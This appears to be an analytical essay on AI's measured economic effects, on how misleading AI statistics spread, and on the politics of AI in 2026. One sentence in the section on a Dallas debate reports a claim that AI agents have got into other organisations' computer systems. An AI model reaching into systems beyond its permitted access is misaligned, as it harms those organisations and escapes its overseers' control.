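Evidence about AI research itself is more direct but less certain. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Output grew less than the amount of code because coding is only part of the job. For instance, if coding had a weight of one third in a researcher's output, eight times the code would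 give 8^(1/3), or twice, the output.

Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption for AI-written code, and others at METR disagree with him. Even a true doubling would not double the rate of progress, because AI research consists largely of experimental training runs, and having more ideas does not give researchers more chips to test them on. Moll and Imas's conditions also apply here. A feedback loop in AI research would produce very capable models, but a new drug would still have to go through clinical trials.

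### An old result about new tools

Forecasts such as Acemoglu's depend on experiments that measure how much AI speeds people up, and the results may no longer hold after the tools change. For example, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reported a 19% slowdown among software developers using the tools of early 2025. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, on projects the developers already knew well. They believed that AI had made them faster, so the trial also showed how far people can misjudge their own speed.

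METR tried to repeat the trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI had slowed the original developers down in the first trial, but this time it cut the time they took by 18%. The result is hard to trust because people were reluctant to work without AI, and METR probably made this problem worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran agents on one task while they worked on another, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR called its data only very weak evidence of how much the effect of AI had changed.

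Both sides of the argument have oversimplified this result. In the follow-up, the estimate for the original developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup, though the change is uncertain because the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an academic review from August, wrongly describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged". METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread because the minus sign means less time. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

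Even an up-to-date figure for developers' speed would not measure what firms gain. *Vibe Coding* also describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As of May 2026, individual developers had kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

### What economists and AI experts expect

In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger and colleagues tried to separate people's views of the technology from their views of the economy. They wrote three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030 and asked for forecasts under each. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public.

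In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all five-day jobs of this kind, and in the rapid one it outperforms people at most mental and physical work. Under the instructions, the scenarios described capability, not adoption, and an ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. That is a much higher standard than METR's 50% time horizon, so GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week does not mean that the moderate scenario has come true.

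The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. The AI specialists gave the two a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Yet the median economist expected GDP to grow by only 2.5% a year, somewhat above the roughly 2% in most official and private forecasts. The economists cited slow and uneven adoption, an ageing population, trade conflict, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

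Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5%. One extra percentage point of growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. In the same scenario, the share of adults in the labour force would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI would account for roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million jobs.

Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) opened by saying that economists predict substantial gains and significant job losses. The striking numbers, though, are forecasts that assume the fastest AI progress. The article later mentioned "the fastest scenarios", but not that economists gave the fastest one a 14% chance. The headline isn't entirely wrong, since economists expected slightly higher growth and a smaller labour force in any case.

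Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from disagreement about how very capable AI would affect the economy, with less coming from disagreement about how fast AI would improve. Economists asked to assume the rapid scenario gave 80% ranges for growth in 2050 that ran from 1% to 7%. Seeing a better model might therefore do little to change a sceptical economist's forecast. The 14% is probably out of date, because the survey closed before most of the scientific results of 2026. Those results matter less to the forecasts within each scenario, which economists made assuming AI already had the capabilities described.

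### AI in the GDP figures

AI already affects GDP, mostly through spending on buildings and chips. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a calculation Furman made in the autumn of 2025. He found that without investment in data centres and information processing technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025. This calculation alone does not establish that AI was keeping the economy going.

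The calculation removes one category of spending from the growth figures and leaves everything else unchanged. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, asks the harder question of what the economy would have looked like without the boom. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

The main reason is imports. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 point of that went on equipment from abroad, which does not count towards American GDP. The boom also pushes up interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Rising share prices made people richer and more willing to spend, and including this, the total effect was about 0.6%. Furman says this is one model, not the definitive truth.

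Neither of his figures is evidence about what AI can do. When a company builds a data centre, that quarter's GDP rises by the same amount whether the chips are later used to discover medicines or sit idle. The effect of AI's capabilities would show up in productivity, where Furman sees signs that are "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues agree that American productivity growth has picked up, but think the causes mostly predate generative AI. Mihov calculates that total factor productivity was falling in 2026, in which case there would be no gain to attribute to AI.

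All of this is consistent with what AI did in mathematics the same year. Most firms hardly use AI, so economic evidence cannot yet show much about what the best models can do.

### Young workers

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms and sorted their occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

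Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Much of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and older workers showed no comparable gap.

On the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use, the gap grew from 15% in August 2025 to 19% today. The first version of the study, published that August, gave a figure of 13%, but that calculation adjusted for changes at each firm. Comparing 13% with 19% therefore overstates the increase, making the gap appear to have grown by half.

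It is uncertain whether AI caused the gap. The evidence for AI is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's data. GPT-4 produced the ratings of job exposure in 2023, so they may misclassify jobs that only a later agent could do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive facts, not estimates of AI's effect.

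Other studies have had mixed findings. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers in the United States and Britain have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which also found a fall among young workers but no link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Their review also cites Gimbel and colleagues, who found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable.

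The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI is responsible, because if it were, we would expect firms that use AI to cut back more than firms that don't. But comparing firms this way has problems, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. Firms that adopt AI early also differ from the rest in other ways, and records of who uses AI are poor. A firm may also stop hiring juniors before it has bought any AI, because it expects AI to do their work soon.

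## How do weak or narrow numbers become common knowledge?

Few firms publish what they gain from AI, so people can easily come to rely on one striking figure. On 18 August 2025 the business magazine Fortune ran the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". A pilot is a small trial before a company commits to a tool. The story, *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), described *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA. This group began at the MIT Media Lab and develops software for connecting AI agents.

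### A 95% failure rate

The figure comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with task-specific AI, meaning tools built for one job, such as reviewing contracts. Of the organisations studied, 60% had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. So 80% had never run a pilot, and a quarter of those that had run one succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did far better on the same chart, where 50% of organisations had piloted one and 40% had implemented one.

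Challapally and colleagues made the mistake before Fortune did. Just below the chart, they refer to a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", and elsewhere they use the same 5% for several different things. *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025), a later story in the trade magazine RCPmag, applied the figure to investments instead of pilots. By January 2026 the investor Rajiv Jain, quoted in *Rajiv Jain on AI malinvestment* (2026), was applying it to projects of every kind.

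| Source | What the 5% or 95% describes |
|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues, chart | 5% of organisations successfully implemented a task-specific tool |
| Challapally and colleagues, summary | 95% of organisations get "zero return" |
| Challapally and colleagues, summary | 5% of "integrated AI pilots" are extracting millions in value |
| Estrada | 5% of pilots achieve "rapid revenue acceleration" and the rest stall |
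| RCPmag | 1 in 20 AI investments pays off |
| *Rajiv Jain on AI malinvestment* | 95% of AI projects "found no real use" |

Only the first row matches the data. "Zero return" is wrong even for the organisations whose pilots did not count as successes, because success required more than a positive return. A note under the chart defines success as a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had remarked on. The appendix defines it differently, as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable indicators, with returns measured six months after the pilot. A tool that broke even, or that staff used every day without anyone noticing a marked gain, would not meet the chart's definition. That definition could also be too generous, since an enthusiastic executive might remark on a gain that never appears in the accounts.

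The report's deployment rates, about 67% for tools developed with outside partners and 33% for tools that companies built themselves, do not fit the 5% either. The overall rate has to lie between these two, so it can't be 25%, let alone 5%, unless "deployment" here means something looser than success. Fortune then misread this comparison, reporting that internal builds succeeded "only one-third as often" when the correct figure is half as often. Three days later, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025) repeated the error in the same magazine.

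Both Fortune articles also describe a study of 150 interviews and 350 employees. The report lists interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and survey responses from 153 senior leaders. The 5% seems to come from the interviews, which would make it two or three organisations. If it was three of 52, the rate was 5.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error. Companies willing to discuss their AI projects may also differ from those that refused, as Challapally and colleagues acknowledge.

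The corrected figure is even less precise. If about ten of the 52 organisations ran a pilot and three succeeded, the success rate was 30%, with an interval from roughly 11% to 60%. "A quarter of those that tried it succeeded" is the correct reading of the chart, but it is very weak evidence about companies in general.

The best-known rebuttal has some of the same faults. In 80,000 Hours' *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026), a podcast episode from April, Rob Wiblin clearly explains the error about pilots and points out that the tools ran on the much weaker models of 2024. But he also says that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit". The chart counted organisations, not applications, and an organisation could be counted for a productivity gain without any profit. He also thinks the headline should have included the report's finding that workers at over 90% of the companies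 regularly used personal chatbot accounts for work. Fortune (2025) had covered this "shadow AI economy" the day after its first story. But the 90% comes from the same small study, so anyone who rejects the 95% for its weak evidence has the same reason to doubt the 90%.

The episode's description says the statistic is "100% wrong" and "not by accident either". According to Wiblin, all four authors worked on AI agents, which could have given them a motive. Their report blames failed projects on tools that do not learn or remember, recommends agents as the remedy, and names NANDA among the systems that could support them. Yet when they asked staff what held AI projects back, the top answer was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about output quality. This is a good reason to distrust the report's advice, but it is not evidence that anyone distorted the data. Kahn, who also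 raised the conflict of interest, saw no indication that NANDA had skewed its results.

Few readers could check any of this at first. Wiblin says the link to the report led to a form that asked for personal details and the reader's plans for the "agentic web". Some journalists did have the report, though. The Digital Insider's *Gen AI makes no financial difference in 95% of cases* (2025) mentions the form and offers a copy for download. Kevin Werbach, a professor at Wharton, read the report and asked NANDA to release its data or retract the report, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025).

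The two MIT researchers among the authors did not answer an analyst's written questions about the method, but MIT's press office did reply. It said in December 2025 that MIT investigators had taken part, but that the work was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed.

By then the number was also known as the statistic that had moved the market. On 19 August, the day after Fortune's story, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4%, the data company Palantir 9.4% and the chip designer Arm 5%. The Digital Insider says "some traders" linked the falls to the report. Kahn gives another possible cause, a remark by Sam Altman that there was a bubble in AI start-ups. Altman meant private companies, whose shares are not on the Nasdaq. The fall in prices cannot show whether AI works, or how much either piece of news contributed, since both arrived at about the same time.

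### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

A number can be accurate and still mislead when it loses its definition. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), about a language model that came close to the best American ones. Training had taken 2.788 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price:

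2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

Pretraining accounted for $5.328 million of the total. Extending the amount of text the model could handle at once cost $238,000, and the later training cost only $10,000.

DeepSeek said the sum covered only the "official training" and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The sum also excluded salaries, because it was a price for chip time.

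The figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate that a model of this size should need about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. It predicted a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing. Since the dollar figure depends heavily on the assumed price, GPU hours are the better number to compare.

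On that measure DeepSeek's efficiency was impressive. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.788 million hours with 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on better chips and performed about as well or worse. That is an elevenfold difference, although the paper notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

Comparisons in dollars are less reliable. *LLMs4All* (2025), a scholarly review, compares the $5.6 million with an estimated $50 to 100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Another review, *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), compares it with about $100 million for GPT-4o. Neither mentions the costs that DeepSeek said its figure excludes. The figures are comparable only if the estimates for OpenAI leave out the same costs, but a reader will probably conclude from them that DeepSeek developed its model for a tenth or less of what OpenAI spent.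 GPT-4 was also nearly two years old when DeepSeek's model came out, and training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year.

A correction can introduce a new error. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a project that tests AI research tools, describes an AI fact-checker that examined a sentence about DeepSeek's costs. The checker correctly objected that the sentence gave 2,788 million GPU hours instead of 2.788 million. But it also said the $5.6 million figure was a "community-derived estimate" that the company's paper did not report, when the paper reports both the figure and the calculation. The project rightly counted the checker's verdict as correct, but the explanation would have misled readers about the figure's source.

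On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for training AI, fell by 17%, cutting the company's market value by nearly $600 billion. Many reports linked the fall to DeepSeek's low costs, reasoning that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed so little computing. But the $5.6 million figure had been public for a month. The new development in January was R1, a model based on V3 that DeepSeek had trained further to reason through problems and then given away. News stories often gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1, but it was the cost of V3's final training run.

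DeepSeek's own chief executive did not think chips had become less important. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Cheaper training can also raise demand for chips, because more companies can afford to train models and each can train more of them. Investors could not tell from the training cost alone whether total demand would rise or fall.

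### Ten Erdős problems

AI enthusiasts leave out qualifications too. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started a website in 2023 to track them. He marks a problem "open" if he does not know of a solution.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, passed this on as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that they had all been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions, and the problems were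 listed as open because Bloom had not known about those papers.

The mistake was easy to make because "found" can mean either worked out or looked up. The Decoder points out that another OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, knew what the model had done and still chose the ambiguous phrase. OpenAI's staff deleted most of the posts and admitted the error. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

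Some critics then exaggerated in the other direction. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But the false claim of originality came from Weil's post. The model had supplied references, which was useful work. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought that searching the literature was the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was getting "fuzzier". But a false announcement about one model is poor evidence about the next model, as became clear over the following months.

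Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced on Christmas morning 2025 that he and his friend Liam Price had got an AI system to solve Problem 333. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Ten days later the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more. It listed the two kinds of result separately, so readers could see at once which were discoveries.

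On 20 May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's "unit distance" conjecture, which mathematicians had generally believed since 1946. Having learned from October, OpenAI published the proof alongside comments from nine mathematicians. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) notes that Bloom, who had objected to Weil's post, supported the result. The ten advances that OpenAI announced on 1 August included three more of Erdős's problems. The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Weil's claim about GPT-5 was false, but a year later AI had done much more than he claimed.

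A list of successes does not give a success rate because, as Tao observes in a lecture, "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom take this lecture as their starting point in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems up to $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other systems solved none.

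Bloom picked the problems for their interest and difficulty from those that neither people nor AI had yet solved, so solving two of them for a few hundred dollars each is a remarkable result. It could easily be misreported as "AI fails 97% of maths problems", which would be wrong for much the same reason as NANDA's 95% headline, because it leaves out which cases the percentage covers.

A headline can give the context for a number in very few words. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, then withdrew three over errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) includes both numbers in its title, so readers can see that OpenAI withdrew about 0.4% of the manuscripts.

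### Where exaggeration enters

The overstatements about pilots and Erdős problems began with people at the source, while DeepSeek's careful definition was lost after publication. Research on health news suggests that overstatement at the source is common. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the scientific papers they described and with the 668 resulting news stories, looking for claims that went further than the papers.

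| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added exaggeration of their own, as the last column shows, but stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the university had done so first. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage.

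This study could not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may each be prone to exaggerate the same findings. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested for a causal effect in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with 312 press releases. They edited some so that the wording matched the strength of the evidence. Of the news headlines that resulted from these releases, 56% matched the evidence, compared with 52% for the other releases. Press offices did not always use the edited wording, and the difference was much larger where they did. But that comparison is no longer random, and offices that accept careful wording may differ in other ways.

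These studies do not show that something similar happens with AI, though it is reasonable to expect it. University press releases normally describe a finished paper, which a journalist can read. Weil made his claim in a social media post, without a paper to support it, and he had a commercial interest in the product.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 105,000 headlines from Upworthy, a website that used to test several headlines for the same story by showing them to different readers at random. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the rate of clicks by 2.3%, for example from 1,000 clicks to about 1,023. The random assignment makes this good evidence that wording affects clicks, at least for one American site in the 2010s, but the effect of a single word is small. Negative wording also cannot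 explain the attention given to the Erdős claim, which spread because it was good news.

Moral language may have a larger effect on what people share. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied over half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each word that was both moral and emotional, such as "greed", was associated with about 20% more retweets. However, the words were not assigned at random, so they may not have caused the difference. In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) found that the result did not hold consistently across other sets of tweets or other reasonable analyses. They also showed that the same kind of analysis could make the letters X, Y and Z appear to increase sharing.

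Content analyses of AI news mostly describe who and what the stories are about. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), which predates ChatGPT, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI centred on the industry's products, initiatives and announcements. In *‘What they're not telling you about ChatGPT’* (2023), Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines from early 2023 by theme and found that impending danger was the most common. Sumner and colleagues compared each story with the evidence behind it, but neither of these studies did. Some warnings are justified, so a count of frightening headlines can't establish how many were exaggerated.

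This only partly explains why the 95% figure became popular. The texts show the change from organisations to pilots and the error that passed from one Fortune article to the next, but we can only infer why so many people believed the number. Wiblin thinks the MIT name was a large part of the reason, and says that he too used to call it "the MIT study". In support of this, Kahn recalls that a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots failed to reach production, yet it had no effect on the stock market. But investors in August 2025 were already looking for reasons to sell, so the two surveys differed in their timing as well as in the name on the cover. Isolating the effect of the name would require showing the same report to similar readers with and without MIT's logo.

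## How do claims about capability become economic and political positions?

In September 2026 Joe Allen, a populist critic of AI, told a hard-right audience in Dallas that a data centre was an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" and that these immigrants had already broken out and invaded other companies. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes the evening as a chance for the new American right to argue about issues that divide it. Part of Allen's claim can be checked, namely that AI agents have got into other organisations' computer systems. By calling the agents immigrants, he also presented them as something the audience should oppose.

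On the left, jodi7768 writes in *Speaking to capital* that to resist or even challenge AI is "to call into question capital itself". People used to hearing AI discussed in either of these ways may well take a remark about what a model can do as a sign of the speaker's politics.

### Useful inventions and ruined investors

"AI is a bubble" means that investors are paying more for AI companies than the companies' future profits will justify. "AI does not work" means that it fails at the jobs people buy it for. Either claim can be true without the other.

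| The technology | The investment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Worth the price | What long-term buyers of AI shares are betting on |
| Works | Overpriced | British railways in the 1840s, internet companies in 2000 |
| Works badly | Overpriced | What the magazine n+1 said of AI in 2025 |
| Works badly | Profitable anyway | Cheap machine-made stockings in the 1810s |

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their peak value by 1850. The trains worked, and the network roughly tripled in length over the same period. Investors lost money because companies built too many competing lines at too high a cost, and passengers got much of the benefit. Similarly, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, while the number of people online kept growing.

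Mounk answers people who expect AI to disappoint by pointing out that the Nasdaq now stands at four times its level before the dot-com crash. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a crash would prove AI useless, but it wouldn't reassure an investor. The index took 15 years to regain its peak, and a fourfold rise over 25 years is less than 6% a year before dividends. Many of the companies never recovered, and some of the later profits went to firms that did not exist in 2000.

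People most often forget the last row of the table. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), the technology journalist Brian Merchant describes the "wide frame", a machine that English stocking makers hated. A craftsman knitted a stocking in one piece, while the wide frame quickly produced pieces of cloth that a less skilled worker could stitch together. The stitched stockings soon came apart at the seam, but factory owners could sell them cheaply and in large numbers.

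Commentators on both sides confuse claims about what AI companies are worth with claims about what their models can do. In 2025 n+1, a left-wing magazine that Transformer quotes, predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that the technology would stop improving. The second prediction proved wrong within weeks, when three much better models came out, but this doesn't refute the first. Mounk, on the other side, counts people who think AI companies are overvalued among the "AI denialists", though a person can think this without doubting what the models can do.

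Share prices reveal little about AI capability, as the markets of autumn 2026 show. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. None of these worries implied that the models had become less capable, and fifteen days later a researcher at Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

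Different figures in Anthropic's accounts can support different opinions of the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. The operating loss was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. So "Anthropic lost $23 billion in three months" is accurate, but it can mislead readers into thinking the company lost that much from running its business.

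The revenue is good evidence that customers find the models useful, though Merchant says that some managers bought AI for fear of missing out and are now alarmed by the bills. Whether the shares are worth their price depends much more on growth. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Revenue grew 47% that quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. If it kept growing 47% a quarter, it would more than quadruple in a year, and the commitments would look manageable. If growth soon stopped, the commitments could ruin the company even though its models could still prove theorems.

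### The dispute over the left

In February 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer that the left was failing to engage with AI because it had decided that chatbots were only autocomplete. He says people who believe this need another explanation for the trillions of dollars going into AI, and they conclude that it must be a con. This leads to an odd picture of the workplace, in which managers are determined to replace people with something that can't do the job.

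He thinks part of the cause is a split among researchers. Those most optimistic about rapid progress moved to companies, which have the computers they need, so the academics whom left-wing readers trust are disproportionately sceptical. Journals also publish slowly, so a peer-reviewed paper may describe a model that is a generation or two old. He expects the left to suffer for its attitude, because it will let others set the terms of the debate and neglect a useful tool. He cites a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI daily for work, compared with 28% of Democratic ones.

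Kagan-Kans's evidence is mostly quotations from magazines, books and social media. They show that the view is common among left-wing writers, but he does not count how many articles take a different view. He also exempts a good part of the left, including Senator Bernie Sanders and other politicians who, he says, hear constituents worry about how capable AI is.

Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Polls regularly find more Americans worried about AI than enthusiastic. Local groups have stopped data centres, several states have passed or debated laws to restrain AI, and the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Merchant credits left-liberal arguments about jobs, energy and the unpaid use of artists' work for much of this. But he concedes that AI executives helped by telling everyone they meant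 to automate the world's jobs.

Later events supported him on public opinion. Brookings cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, 40 of which went against the industry. That result is remarkable, even though places that hold such votes are likely to be places where opposition is already strong.

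None of this answers Kagan-Kans, who was writing about whether the left understands what AI can do. A movement can win or lose a vote whether or not its account of the technology is accurate. *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) also observes that opposition to data centres does not follow party lines, so these votes were not necessarily victories for the left.

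In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Gita Jackson disputed the premise that the left hates technology. Jackson knows leftists who love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines. They judge any technology by whether it improves their lives and livelihoods, and by who profits. Jackson was once optimistic about Silicon Valley, then watched companies such as Uber promise less work and leave people working more. On this view, opposition to AI comes from experience with the companies and doesn't depend on a theory of how language models work.

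This is a fair correction to the idea that the left hates technology. But Jackson also says that AI has so far improved life only for those who stand to get rich from it. That factual claim is too strong, because many of the software developers METR studied did not want to work without AI, and most of them will not get rich from it. They could still earn less because of AI, even if they like using it.

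In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy mostly sides with Kagan-Kans, though she runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. She thinks the left has gained ground largely because the industry behaves so badly. The left's own message is about corporate power and "algorithmic bias", while the right talks about children, relationships and what it means to be human. She came to this view partly at a conference in New Orleans, where she had never met 97% of the people but agreed on a joint declaration with religious leaders, bereaved parents and right-leaning influencers.

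Bracy also says that whether the left is wrong about AI's abilities "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because AI is already changing society. But she adds that people can't build a political programme around a technology they have dismissed as unimportant, so their beliefs about its capabilities still matter to her plan.

### Wages without competence

Blix and Glimmer had made a more radical argument in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* by July 2025, before the dispute began. They define hype as a promise that AI can do something it can't, or will soon do something it won't. They say that pointing out hype is worthwhile but would solve hardly any of the problems AI causes, because people with power can use a bad tool to get what they want.

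Blix and Glimmer give the example of an American government programme that uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose opinions the government dislikes. The system will make mistakes, but if the aim is to frighten people into silence, the mistakes help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. This argument depends on Blix and Glimmer's reading of the government's aims, but it shows how an inaccurate system can still be effective.

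One economic argument is that AI can push down wages without matching the people it competes with. Suppose a translator charges $1,000 for a manual. The client could instead pay $400 for a machine translation with a quick human edit, but considers the result worth $200 less. The alternative effectively costs the client $600, so the translator has to cut the fee by 40%, to $600, to keep the work.

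Merchant has spoken to hundreds of workers and heard many such stories. Translators now check AI output, often for less money, and illustrators have lost the routine commissions for internal presentations that used to pay the rent. He finds these people by asking for stories about AI harming their work, so his interviews can show how this harm happens but not how common it is.

The same example shows why hype matters more than Blix and Glimmer allow. If exaggerated advertising persuades the client that the machine version is worth only $50 less, the translator has to drop to $450. Exposing the exaggeration would then be worth $150 to the translator. Similarly, a union that knows a tool cannot do its members' work can resist an employer's empty threat to replace them with it.

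Capability also affects which remedy makes sense. Jon Bateman, interviewing Merchant, pointed out that if companies are only using AI as an excuse for layoffs and the technology flops, the trend would probably end fairly quickly. It won't end quickly if AI keeps improving. The conservative columnist Ross Douthat, in *The left need sharper AI politics*, says the left will have to choose between preserving human jobs, even inefficient ones, and taxing AI's profits to pay everyone an income. The second plan works only if AI produces a great deal of wealth. Rules about pay and quality would be useful even if AI stayed mediocre.

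Some of the European left once wanted machines to take over as much work as possible. In *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, Kayser-Bril recalls *Inventing the Future*, a book by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams that called for "full automation" and a universal basic income. Germany's Social Democrats promised in 2024 that digital productivity gains would shorten working hours, then dropped the promise in 2025. Williams and an elected official from Die Linke, a party to the left of the Social Democrats, both told Kayser-Bril that a left-wing vision of AI must start by seeing the industry as a financial enterprise.

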